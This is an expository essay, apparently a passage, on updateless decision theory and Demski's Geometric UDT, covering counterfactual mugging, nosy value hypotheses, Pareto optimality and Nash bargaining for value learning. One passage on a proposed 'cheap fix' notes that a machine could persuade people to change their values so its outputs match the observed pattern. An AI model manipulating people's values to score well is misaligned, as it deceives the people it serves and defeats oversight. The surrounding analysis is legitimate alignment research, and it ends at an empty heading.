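# Pareto improvements and updateless decision theory when utility hypotheses conflict

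## Updateless choice, uncertain values and Pareto improvements

Decision theorists often model an agent that is unsure what it ought to want as holding several candidate sets of values, each with a probability. One way for such an agent to choose is to treat the candidates as parties to a negotiation and look for a plan from which they all gain. In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski (2025) proposed a rule of this sort, based on the Nash bargaining solution (an economists' formula for sharing the gains from an agreement), and pointed out a flaw in it. Suppose that two candidates want exactly opposite things, and that a change of plan would help a third without affecting any of the others. Demski's rule ranks this change no higher than leaving things alone, even though the rule is meant to find gains from trade.

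### Choosing a policy by the prior

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent rarely knows what its choices will lead to, so the standard theory evaluates a choice by its expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 3. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible observation, or a lottery over such rules.

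In most decision theories, an agent revises its prior probabilities after observing something, then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities. Causal and evidential decision theory, the two best known, differ on what it means for an action to lead to an outcome, but both are "updateful" in this sense. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) first described updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior probabilities and follows it whatever it later observes.

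The difference shows up in a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is one that would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. Taking utility to be simply dollars, the policy of paying has a prior expected value of

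0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing has a value of $0. The UDT agent therefore pays. An updateful agent has seen the tails, so its probability for heads is now zero, and it compares losing $100 with losing nothing. It refuses. Since Omega foresees the refusal, such an agent would have got nothing on heads either.

Paying can look like a failure to notice which way the coin fell. The forum writer cousin_it (2010), discussing *Another attempt to explain UDT*, accepts something close to that description. In this account, the agent assigns fixed weights to a heads-universe and a tails-universe, sees that its decision has consequences in both, and picks the decision with the larger weighted sum. The calculation does not depend on which universe the agent is in.

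Whether paying is the better policy, however, depends heavily on the prior. One commenter under Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better once p passes about 0.33. An updateless agent evaluates policies using the probabilities it started with, so if those are bad, later evidence cannot correct them.

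The agent still responds to what it sees, because a policy is a rule for responding to observations. Often the best policy by the prior has the agent act just as an updateful agent would. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Under the policy with the best average score, the agent states 1/2 at first and, if the first ball is red, 4/9 next, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. Ordinary updating gives the same answers, but this agent reaches them without revising its prior.

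Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, picked one action at a time. On receiving an observation, the agent took the action with the highest expected utility according to its prior. This can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. Let q be the agent's probability that its counterpart asks for $10, and suppose the agent treats that choice as independent of its own. Asking for $10 is then worth 10q dollars and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 if q is above 2/3. Its counterpart reasons the same way, so the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

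Dai's repair of 2010, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies. "Always ask for $20" is worth $20, "always ask for $10" is worth $10, and any policy that varies with the coin is worth nothing, so the choice is easy. In symbols the agent adopts

π* = argmax over π of E[U | the agent follows π],

where E is the expectation under the prior and U is utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, spells out the order of operations: the algorithm scores every mapping from inputs to outputs before it consults any input, keeps the best mapping, and then looks up its response. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, present policy selection as one of two recent insights that promise to take decision theory past its standard formulations. From here on UDT means version 1.1, which is also Demski's usage.

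### The case for not updating

The main argument for handing over $100 after tails, when the agent knows it will not get the prize, appeals to what the agent would have wanted before the toss. At that point, an updateful agent calculates that a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so it would sign a contract binding it to pay. After tails, it would refuse to pay if it could. This makes it dynamically inconsistent and gives it a motive to rewrite its own decision procedure if it is able to. A UDT agent already acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wished to make. According to the argument, it therefore has no reason, by UDT's own standards, to replace UDT. This property is called reflective consistency.

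The LessWrong entry qualifies the argument. If Omega has already scanned the agent, a causal decision theorist declines to commit even before learning how the coin fell, because no present choice can affect the scan. And an agent that gives some probability to being the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction may decide to pay while still updating in the usual way. So the inconsistency affects updateful agents as people usually describe them, but perhaps not every agent that updates.

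*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when a property of an agent "tiles", meaning that the agent has no motive to change it over time. The paper gives a short proof for UDT 1.1 that assumes a fair world, in which rewards and penalties depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent computes it. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The two policies have equal expected utility in a fair world, so no self-modifying policy can do strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

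The theorem is valid but shows little, as Demski and colleagues themselves point out. A single maximization fixes every choice at once, so there is no later decision for an earlier one to trust. A capable agent would have to think afresh in new situations, and its earlier self could not know in advance what it would conclude. They get closer to this case with UDT 1.0, but they need five assumptions. One restricts each self-modifying act to changing a single response. Another requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its best later action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. For agents with limited computing power, they offer only conjectures.

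Existing versions of UDT also seem to do badly in some cases. In one, two players each write down a claim on $10, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than $10. A weak player can demand $9, expecting a far more powerful opponent to work out the demand and claim only $1. The powerful player is updateless about coins but not about logical facts, and it can compute the weak player's demand, which is a logical fact. cousin_it listed this problem and four others, and thirteen years later Dai judged in a comment that at least four of the five remained open. The reflective-consistency argument is therefore best read as a conjecture about ideal agents, with proofs in some simple cases. Demski claims no more than this, and says he is not offering a watertight argument that a superintelligent machine should use UDT.

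### Values as a fact about the world

UDT as described so far takes the utility function as settled. Demski allows for doubt about it by including the correct values among the facts that make up each world. A world here is a complete list of propositions, each marked true or false, and a utility function assigns each world a score. One that values puppies might count the locations that contain a puppy. The agent's overall utility function scores a world by its puppies if puppies are the correct value in that world, and by its rainbows if rainbows are.

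Each candidate, together with its prior probability, is a utility hypothesis. Write p_i for the probability of hypothesis i and V_i(π) for the utility that hypothesis i expects from policy π, that is, the expected score if i is correct and the agent follows π. As long as the agent's policy has no influence on which values are correct, the expected utility of a policy is the weighted average

p_1 V_1(π) + p_2 V_2(π) + … + p_n V_n(π),

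and a UDT agent maximizes this average. Uncertainty about values has become uncertainty about the world, and the machinery for coins and urns applies to it unchanged.

A commenter under Demski's post objected to this translation, arguing that people are not Bayesians uncertain about a fixed right answer. They want to follow a good process for working out what to value, and a well-built machine would follow that process too. Demski replies that value uncertainty makes sense wherever the preferences people can articulate may differ from their true ones. Demski agrees that plain averaging is correct if an even split between puppies and rainbows really is the best statement of what someone wants. But if the split only reflects ignorance of what they want, one of the two hypotheses is right, and an agent that disregards it has failed them. The rest of the analysis assumes this second reading,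 and anyone who rejects it will see little reason to let hypotheses bargain.

Demski considers a superintelligent machine that serves human values. People cannot write those values down directly, so the machine has to learn them. Value learning here means only that the machine starts out uncertain about human values and then observes relevant evidence. A machine that believed whatever people said they wanted would qualify. As an updateful machine gathers evidence, it assigns more probability to the correct hypothesis and increasingly acts on it. A UDT machine never changes its weights p_i. If it started with even odds, it still uses even odds to choose its policy after overwhelming evidence that people want puppies, so one might suspect that it cannot learn values at all.

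The urn example suggests that the suspicion is premature, since a policy can be to make puppies on seeing evidence for puppies and rainbows on seeing evidence for rainbows. Whether such a policy is best depends on how the possible worlds are linked. Demski and colleagues give a general condition based on splitting the prior expectation into branches, one for each possible observation. If the agent's actions in one branch do not affect the probabilities of the branches or the expected utility in the others, then UDT does in that branch what an updateful agent would do.

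They test the idea on a version of the mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If Omega decides whether to pay on heads by considering only what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the agent does best to estimate the bias and act on the estimate. With Nesov's stakes, it should pay unless it estimates the probability of tails to be above 100/101. If Omega instead averages over what the agent would have done after all the practice tosses it might have seen, the evidence is irrelevant, and the agent pays however biased the coin looks.

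UDT learns values without difficulty when each hypothesis assigns utility only to what happens in worlds where that hypothesis is correct. It has trouble with nosy hypotheses, which also assign utility to what happens in worlds where a different hypothesis is correct.

### Changes that harm no hypothesis

A Pareto improvement is a change of policy that raises expected utility under at least one hypothesis and lowers it under none. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no Pareto improvement on it exists, and weakly Pareto-optimal if no change raises expected utility under every hypothesis. The weak condition is easier to meet because it holds whenever there is even one hypothesis under which no change raises expected utility.

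Take three hypotheses and four policies, along with any lotteries over the four. The entries are the values V_i.

| Policy | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Policy A is not even weakly Pareto-optimal, since moving to B raises all three numbers. Policy B is weakly Pareto-optimal because it scores 10 under hypothesis 1 and no policy or lottery scores higher, so no change can raise all three. But B is not Pareto-optimal, because C scores 3 more under hypothesis 2 and no less under the others. C is Pareto-optimal because only B, C and lotteries between them score 10 under hypothesis 1, and none of these improves on C.

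Policy D is also Pareto-optimal, because no other policy gives hypothesis 3 as much as 9, but it gives hypothesis 1 only half of what A does. If the three hypotheses are equally probable, D has the highest average, 22/3 against 7 for C, so a UDT agent would choose it. A Pareto-optimal policy can therefore still neglect a hypothesis, and Demski moves from averaging to bargaining to protect against this.

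One merit of averaging is that a Pareto improvement always raises the average if every hypothesis has a positive prior probability, because at least one term goes up and none goes down. An agent that maximizes the average therefore never chooses B when C is available. With zero weights allowed, B can look acceptable, since B and C tie at 10 if all the weight is on hypothesis 1. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that a list of utilities is Pareto-optimal exactly when it survives a finite series of weighted maximizations, each breaking the ties left by the one before, with weights that are all positive by the end. In a second round with equal weights, C totals 21 and B totals 18, so B is eliminated.

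Suppose hypotheses 1 and 2 were opposed, so that any change of policy that raised utility under one lowered it under the other. No change could then strictly raise utility under all three hypotheses, so every available policy would be weakly Pareto-optimal. This would include a policy with utility 0 under hypothesis 3, even if another policy would raise that to 9 without lowering utility under the other two. An agent guaranteed only weak Pareto-optimality could therefore pass up that improvement indefinitely.

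## Utility hypotheses that care about other worlds

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski uses two versions of one story to show how nosy hypotheses can stop a UDT agent from learning values. The designers of a superintelligent machine have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, rainbows and puppies, and give each a probability of one half. People value rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will have seen enough of humanity to know which world it is in. It will then fill the universe with rainbows or puppies.

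### Puppies and rainbows

In the local version of the story, neither hypothesis is nosy. Filling rainbow-world with rainbows is worth 100, filling puppy-world with puppies is worth 90 because puppies are harder to produce in bulk, and anything else is worth 0. The machine can make two observations and respond to each in two ways, so it has four policies.

| Policy (local version) | Utility if rainbows are correct | Utility if puppies are correct | Expected utility |
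|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Defy the evidence: puppies in rainbow-world, rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the evidence: rainbows in rainbow-world, puppies in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Following the evidence has the highest expected utility, so a UDT machine acts as an updateful one would and makes whatever people turn out to value. This policy scores 95, and the best policy that ignores the observation scores 50, so the observation is worth 45 points to the machine.

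In the nosy version, each hypothesis assigns as much utility to the other world as to its own. Under the puppy hypothesis, a puppy-world full of puppies is worth 90, and a rainbow-world full of puppies is worth another 90.

| Policy (nosy version) | Utility if rainbows are correct | Utility if puppies are correct | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
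| Defy the evidence | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Follow the evidence | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT machine now makes rainbows whatever it observes, even in puppy-world, where it has conclusive evidence that people want puppies. Following the evidence in both worlds is no better than doing the opposite in both, because either policy yields one universe of rainbows and one of puppies, and under both hypotheses it doesn't matter which universe has which.

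Equal concern for both worlds is an extreme assumption, but UDT can fail to learn with much less concern for the other world. Let k be the weight a hypothesis gives to the other world relative to its own, so that k = 0 in the local version and k = 1 in the nosy version. In puppy-world, making puppies adds 0.5 × 90 = 45 to the expected utility, and making rainbows adds 0.5 × k × 100 = 50k. The machine therefore fails to learn once k exceeds 0.9, because it makes rainbows even in puppy-world. If rainbows had a prior probability of three quarters, the two amounts would be 22.5 and 75k, and the threshold would fall to 0.3. At even odds, with a universe of rainbows worth 10,000 instead of 100, it would fall to 0.009. Even a slightly nosy hypothesis can therefore determine what the machine does in a world where that hypothesis is false, if its stakes are high enough.

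Only the rainbow hypothesis has a k in this calculation. The machine still favors the rainbow hypothesis in puppy-world when the puppy hypothesis assigns no utility to rainbow-world, so one nosy hypothesis is enough to stop the machine from learning.

### Facts about one world inside another

Demski's framework does not obviously leave room for nosy hypotheses. The machine's overall utility function scores rainbow-world by its rainbows, so the puppies there don't seem to count toward any score.

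Events in other worlds can matter to a utility hypothesis indirectly, because one world can contain facts about another. Suppose that someone in puppy-world runs a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, including the machine. The simulated machine follows the same policy as the real one, so a policy of making puppies in rainbow-world puts simulated puppies into puppy-world, where a puppy hypothesis may count them. Demski's argument needs only a good proxy for what would have happened in other possible worlds. Someone in puppy-world might already supply one by carefully thinking through what the machine would have done in rainbow-world. The argument does not require that other possible worlds exist, or that there is a definite truth about what would have happened in them.

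Mathematics may supply another without anyone running or imagining anything. If mathematical statements are true or false, some of them specify rainbow-world and puppy-world, or approximate them well. Demski's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can form patterns that carry out any computation. Someone who cares what happens in the Game of Life as an abstract object, and not just in the copies running on actual computers, has nosy values. So does someone whose love of puppies extends to puppy-like patterns in it.

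Beliefs can have the same effect even when the utility function is strictly local. For example, Omega might simulate rainbow-world from within puppy-world, then create or destroy real puppies depending on what the machine does in the simulation. A hypothesis that counts only the real puppies in puppy-world would then give the machine a reason to behave differently in rainbow-world.

These examples make nosy hypotheses hard to rule out, but they do not show that k is close to 1. A puppy in a simulation, or one that exists only as a consequence of arithmetic, might matter very little compared with a live one. The nosy version of the story is best read as a limiting case, and the thresholds above show how far from that limit the problem starts.

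### From vegetarians to lizards

Demski credits the discovery and the name "nosy neighbors" to Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. The idea came up in a 2018 exchange between Demski, Appel and Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it. Demski imagined a UDT agent unsure whether vegetarians or meat-eaters are right. A local vegetarian hypothesis counts only the meat eaten in the world where vegetarians are right, while a nosy one also counts the meat eaten in the world where meat-eaters are right.

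cousin_it doubted that anyone sensible has nosy values. He compared them to thanking Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and then concluding that eating cows would have been wrong even if Zeus had revealed that they have none. Appel accepted the comparison but did not find the attitude so irrational. Someone who contemplates a mathematical universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good might reasonably hope for a cosmic ray to flip the sign of an agent's utility function there. Appel's worry was practical. If a machine's prior includes values with preferences about all worlds, those values will dictate part of what it does in ours.

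In reply, cousin_it changed the example so that the information about cows came from a computer that might have malfunctioned. One could then reasonably hold that eating cows would be wrong even if the computer had reported that cows have no feelings, and two local hypotheses with unreliable evidence can represent this view. The change does not address Appel's torture case, where the evidence is not in question and the objection is to what happens in the other universe.

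Demski also mentioned a possible limit on the damage, which is that nosiness might behave like probability, so that any concern a hypothesis gives to other worlds reduces its concern for its own. In the puppy example, suppose that each hypothesis has a fixed amount of concern, that the rainbow hypothesis divides it equally between the two worlds, and that the puppy hypothesis gives all of it to puppy-world. Making rainbows in puppy-world then adds 0.5 × 50 = 25, and making puppies adds 45, so the machine learns and makes puppies there. But if both hypotheses divide their concern equally, puppies add only 22.5 and rainbows win again. The limit therefore protects a local hypothesis from a nosy one of equal weight, but doesn't help when both are nosy.

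The discussion resumed in 2024, after Demski published an essay arguing that UDT can fail to learn. cousin_it responded with an example involving two envelopes. One contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. A UDT agent with time to finish the computation opens the right envelope, and one without time opens neither, so neither agent seems to need to update. Demski answered with the puppies and rainbows example, crediting the local version to cousin_it and adding the nosy one. cousin_it replied that a nosy hypothesis about the envelopes would have to be something like "the left one contains the $100, even in the world where the right one does", and asked for a scenario in which that made sense.

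Demski's essay gives an example that concerns beliefs. An agent's prior gives even odds to starting out on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. (They have to overlook the agent's response to their own offer, since adopting a policy to please them is itself updateless.) On Earth, the agent expects to meet Omega and its coin. If the lizards' reward is R dollars, a policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × R. If R is more than $4,950, the agent refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard. If Lizard World has a probability of one in a million, a reward above about $4.95 billion has the same effect.

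The rival being No-mega worked in much the same way. Demski argues more generally that an agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and that such a prior will include many odd possibilities like the lizards. One commenter replied that updating agents have this problem too, since they might suspect that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski grants this but thinks UDT is significantly worse off, because it has the lizard problem as well. That seems right, because an updating agent can observe that it is on Earth and stop giving any weight to Lizard World, even though it cannot so easily rule out an afterlife.

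A second commenter pointed out that the prior might also contain anti-lizards, who punish what the lizards reward, and that the lizards matter only if they outweigh the anti-lizards. Demski conceded that the essay had overstated the problem and made a weaker claim instead. Under a broad prior that wasn't designed to avoid this problem, other possibilities will probably influence the agent more than what it knows about its own world in many situations. Rough cancellation is not enough if the stakes are high. For example, suppose lizards with a probability of one in a million offer $10 billion for refusing Omega, while beings with a probability of 0.4 in a million offer the same amount for paying. Refusing is worth $10,000 and paying is worth about $4,000 + $4,950 = $8,950, so the agent still refuses.

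### Whether always making rainbows is a mistake

The commenter under *Geometric UDT* who denied that people are uncertain about a fixed right answer also defended the machine that makes rainbows in puppy-world. On this view, if neither hypothesis distinguishes between the worlds, there is no point in finding out which world is actual, and the machine should make whichever takes fewer resources to make.

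The figures support the claim about finding out. In the nosy version, the best policy that ignores the observation scores 100 and no policy that uses it scores more, so the observation is worth nothing. Under each hypothesis, a policy's score is the same whichever world is actual, but different policies still score differently. Under the puppy hypothesis, always making rainbows scores 0 and following the evidence scores 90. Always making rainbows has the higher average, 100 to 95, but taking that average requires a common scale for the two sets of values. If the designers had set the value of a universe of puppies at 110, the same argument would have the machine always make puppies.

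Demski first replied by distinguishing a 50-50 split that states what someone wants from one that expresses ignorance of what they want. The commenter asked whether this distinction still matters when both hypotheses are nosy. It does not matter for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because the sum is the same whether the weights of one half represent ignorance or equal liking. The distinction can change the choice only if there is some reason to depart from the average.

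Demski offers such a reason and describes it as having "a somewhat frequentist flavor". A statistician may assume a population has some true frequency and look for a method with guarantees that hold whatever that frequency is. Demski likewise assumes people have true values and looks for a policy with guarantees that hold whatever those values are. Always making rainbows has no such guarantee. If puppies are the correct value, it leads to a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided, because it had the evidence in time. Following the evidence guarantees at least 90 whichever value is correct.

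Demski goes too far, though, in suggesting that the alternative to maximizing the average is provably better by people's true values, whatever they are. It is at least as good by those values as an updateful machine, but it can be worse than a machine that always makes rainbows. If rainbows are correct, that machine scores 200, and any policy that produces puppies in either world scores less. Following the evidence protects against the possibility that puppies are correct. Compared with always making rainbows, it scores 90 more if puppies are correct and 100 less if rainbows are, which lowers expected utility by 5. The loss can be much larger when the stakes are different. If a universe of rainbows is worth 10,000, always making rainbows has an expected utility of 10,000 and following the evidence has one of 5,045.

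Demski mentions Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities can't be assigned, as a possible reason to take the insurance. Without probabilities there is no average to maximize, so it is reasonable to compare worst cases, which are 0 for always making rainbows and 90 for following the evidence. But Demski says this has not been the argument so far, and the designers in the story do have probabilities.

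Demski nearly concedes the commenter's point in an earlier draft, posted below the reply. There Demski calls the all-rainbow policy an avoidable catastrophe, then breaks off and grants that the value of tying a superintelligence's values to ours "relies on an assumption of non-nosyness". The finished reply contains nearly the same statement, but it summarizes the commenter's position and covers only the argument from expected utility. Only this restricted statement is defensible. At k = 1 expected utility gives the machine no reason to learn, though with the story's original numbers it gives one whenever k is below 0.9. The guarantee of 90 does not come from averaging, so the concession does not affect it.

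The nosy version of the story assumes, as Demski points out, that people want whatever they value to prevail even in universes where they value something else. This is hard to believe for tastes, since someone who likes chocolate has no wish to feed it to a version of themselves who hates it. It is much more plausible for moral convictions, as Appel's torture example suggests. One reader objected to Demski's label for local hypotheses, "nice neighbors", because such neighbours would not mind if everyone around them were being tortured. People probably have values of both sorts, so a realistic machine would fall somewhere between the two versions.

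In the 2024 exchange, Demski acknowledged that someone comfortable with nosy hypotheses could regard the whole problem as another counterfactual mugging. A machine that switches from following the evidence to always making rainbows loses 90 in puppy-world and gains 100 in rainbow-world, at even odds, just as an agent that pays Omega accepts a loss on tails for a gain on heads. Anyone who pays Omega because paying is better in expectation under the prior needs a reason to treat puppy-world differently. One reason, suggested in Demski's essay, is that the prior in a thought experiment is correct by stipulation, while the prior that designers write into a machine may be bad. Omega's coin is fair, but the even odds on puppies and rainbows reflect only what the designers did not know when they built the machine, so it is much less clear that those odds should determine what happens to the universe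 afterwards.

### Keeping nosy hypotheses out

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. With only local hypotheses left, the machine follows the evidence. Demski objects that human values may well be nosy. If they are, the designers would have given the correct hypothesis a probability of zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

In the puppy example, this mistake does less harm than one might expect. If people's true values are nosy puppy values and the designers have kept only the local versions, the machine follows the evidence and scores 90 by the true values, whereas always making rainbows would score 0. The loss is more serious when something matters greatly under a nosy hypothesis but hardly at all under the local one. Suppose there are two ways to make rainbows, and the slightly faster one causes terrible suffering. A machine with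 only a local rainbow hypothesis for rainbow-world picks the faster method, even if people in puppy-world would find the suffering there intolerable and preventing it would mean only slightly fewer rainbows.

It is also hard to say what to exclude. A ban on utility functions that refer to simulations or mathematics would exclude some fairly ordinary concerns, such as the welfare of simulated minds. The designers could try capping k instead of setting it to zero, but a safe cap depends on the stakes. It was 0.9 in the original example and 0.009 when rainbows were worth 10,000. Designers who inspected utility functions would still miss the case where Omega creates or destroys puppies, because the utility function in that case is already local.

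cousin_it suspected that nosy hypotheses make no sense, in which case excluding them would seem to lose nothing. Demski replied that the argument does not need them to make sense. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is hard to identify without first learning something about the world. To list in advance every hypothesis the machine should ignore, its designers would already need to know much of what they are building it to find out.

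Another commenter under *Geometric UDT* proposed a "cheap fix" that changes the machine's preferences and leaves its prior alone. The machine will observe people, fit a model of their values to the data, and act on the model. The commenter saw the mistake as having it promote the modelled values globally, across every world it considered possible. Instead, it should prefer only that its own outputs match the pattern it actually observes. In puppy-world the pattern is puppies, so making puppies scores well there and making rainbows scores nothing, which restores the table for the local version.

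The fix works in the example, but if people's values are nosy, the machine ignores the part that concerns other worlds, so Demski's objection to zero probabilities applies here as well. The proposal also relies on the story's implicit assumption that the machine cannot affect which pattern it observes. A machine that could persuade the people of puppy-world to want rainbows would match the new pattern and score 100 instead of 90. To prevent this, its preferences would have to refer to what people valued before it intervened, which is harder to specify than a match with the data.

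Neither approach helps with Lizard World, where all the utilities can be local and the problem comes from the probability the agent gives to lizards. Demski keeps nosy hypotheses in the prior, but has the agent choose a policy by bargaining among the hypotheses instead of averaging their utilities.

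## How Geometric UDT bargains between hypotheses

Geometric UDT combines two earlier ideas, one about agents whose priors leave something out and one that treats branches of possibility as parties that can make deals with each other.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent depends heavily on its prior, which may leave out possibilities it has never thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice's opponent can predict what she will do. If she is certain to keep going, the opponent swerves, so she commits to never swerving. Then the other car keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. A crash has a payoff of −10 for her, so if crazy drivers have a prior probability of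 p, her commitment is worth −10p. Being ready to swerve is worth −1, because an opponent who predicts it keeps going. Had she thought of crazy drivers at the start, she would have chosen to be ready to swerve for any p above 0.1.

A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan even when it learns of new possibilities. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had, given the possibilities it now knows about, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. It is still updateless, because it does not treat the oncoming car as evidence that this driver is crazy. But it can be exploited. A normal driver who foresees Alice's change of mind can keep going on purpose, to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also be safe from this sort of exploitation. They prefer the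 version that is sometimes exploited, and leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values too.

Demski's August 2024 essay *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which introduced Lizard World, begins with an endless counterfactual mugging. Omega makes the same offer every week, always based on the same coin flip, which landed tails long ago. A UDT agent pays every time, because if paying is the best policy for one week, it is the best policy for all of them. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish for still paying by the hundredth week.

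A second thought experiment in the essay is closer to value learning. In it, designers know the right utility function for a machine but have two candidate priors, and the machine will be able to tell which is correct. If acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct prior, the designers would want the machine to update on which one is correct, though they might still want it to be updateless about coin flips.

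Appel and Scott Garrabrant had separately suggested to Demski that branches of possibility might bargain with each other. The essay gives no rule for such bargaining and lists finding a sensible one as an open problem. A footnote works through a toy case in which Omega comes five times with the same coin, and the agent starts with $500 and maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

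| Payments made | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Two payments give the largest product. A UDT agent would pay all five times, since each payment adds $4,950 to its average wealth. The product peaks earlier because each further $100 is a larger fraction of the wealth left in the tails branch. If the agent can use lotteries, and Omega's reward depends on the probability of each payment, the agent should pay twice for certain and a third time with probability 0.475, which raises the product of expected wealth to about 6,376,000.

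The result depends on what happens if the branches fail to agree. Demski justifies the product by assuming that they would then have $0 each, but an agent that refuses Omega keeps its $500 however the coin lands. If that $500 is the baseline, n payments gain the heads branch $10,000n and cost the tails branch $100n. The tails branch has nothing to gain from any deal, so the agent makes no payments. Demski says the same about the ordinary mugging, and imagines that paying might form part of some larger bargain. For example, a second being could use the same coin to offer the opposite deal, asking for $100 on heads and rewarding the agent on tails. Paying both would leave each branch $9,900 better off.

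### Nash's bargaining problem

The product comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two people who can cooperate in several ways but cannot affect each other without consent. In its main example, Bill and Jack have small goods to barter but no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 in total to him and 9 to Jack. Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 4 in total to him and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no exchange has a larger product of gains than 12 × 5 = 60.

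Nash represents each possible agreement as a point on a graph, with Bill's utility on one axis and Jack's on the other. The disagreement point, where they do not cooperate, is at zero for both. Nash assumes that the set of points is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries ensure this, because a lottery between two agreements falls on the line between them. He also assumes that the set is bounded and includes its edge, so that some point has the largest product of the two utilities.

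He then looks for a general method of picking one point from any such set, subject to these conditions:

- The method never picks a point if another point gives both people more.
- Removing options that the method did not pick does not change its choice.
- If the set looks the same when the two people trade places, they get equal utilities.
- Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the agreement.

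Nash treats the last condition as part of what utility means, while *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) states it explicitly. The only method that meets all four conditions picks the point with the largest product of gains.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No point in the set can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where utilities sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, the method would have to pick (1, 1), the best of the points that give both people the same utility. Shrinking the square back to the original set removes only options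 that the method did not pick, so it still picks (1, 1).

Nash considers only cases in which both people could gain. In Roth's precise statement, at least one available agreement must be strictly better than disagreement for both. Bill and Jack can meet this requirement even if all they can win is a single prize that they cannot divide, because tossing a coin for it gives each a positive expected gain. But if anything that helps Bill hurts Jack, the theory does not apply. When the requirement holds, the largest product of gains is positive, so raising one person's gain without lowering the other's would make the product larger still, which is impossible. The solution is therefore Pareto-optimal, although Nash's first condition requires only weak Pareto-optimality.

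Roth proved that the first condition can be replaced by requiring that everyone end up strictly better off than at the disagreement point, and that the result also holds for more than two parties. This suits Demski, who wants to improve on the updateful policy under every hypothesis and will usually have more than two hypotheses.

The agent computes the agreement between hypotheses by itself, so Nash's conditions have to make sense as rules for that computation rather than for a negotiation. The condition that multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by a positive constant must not change the agreement is especially useful, since puppies and rainbows have no common scale and averaging favours whichever hypothesis has the larger numbers. Multiplying all the utilities under one hypothesis by 100 multiplies every Nash product by 100 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

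Equal treatment is harder to justify. Nash interprets it as equal bargaining skill, which hypotheses do not have. Here it means that a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 counts as much in the product as one with a probability of 0.99. *Geometric UDT* does not defend the conditions one by one. It says that the Nash solution has some nice properties but that Demski chose it mostly out of habit.

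### The rule step by step

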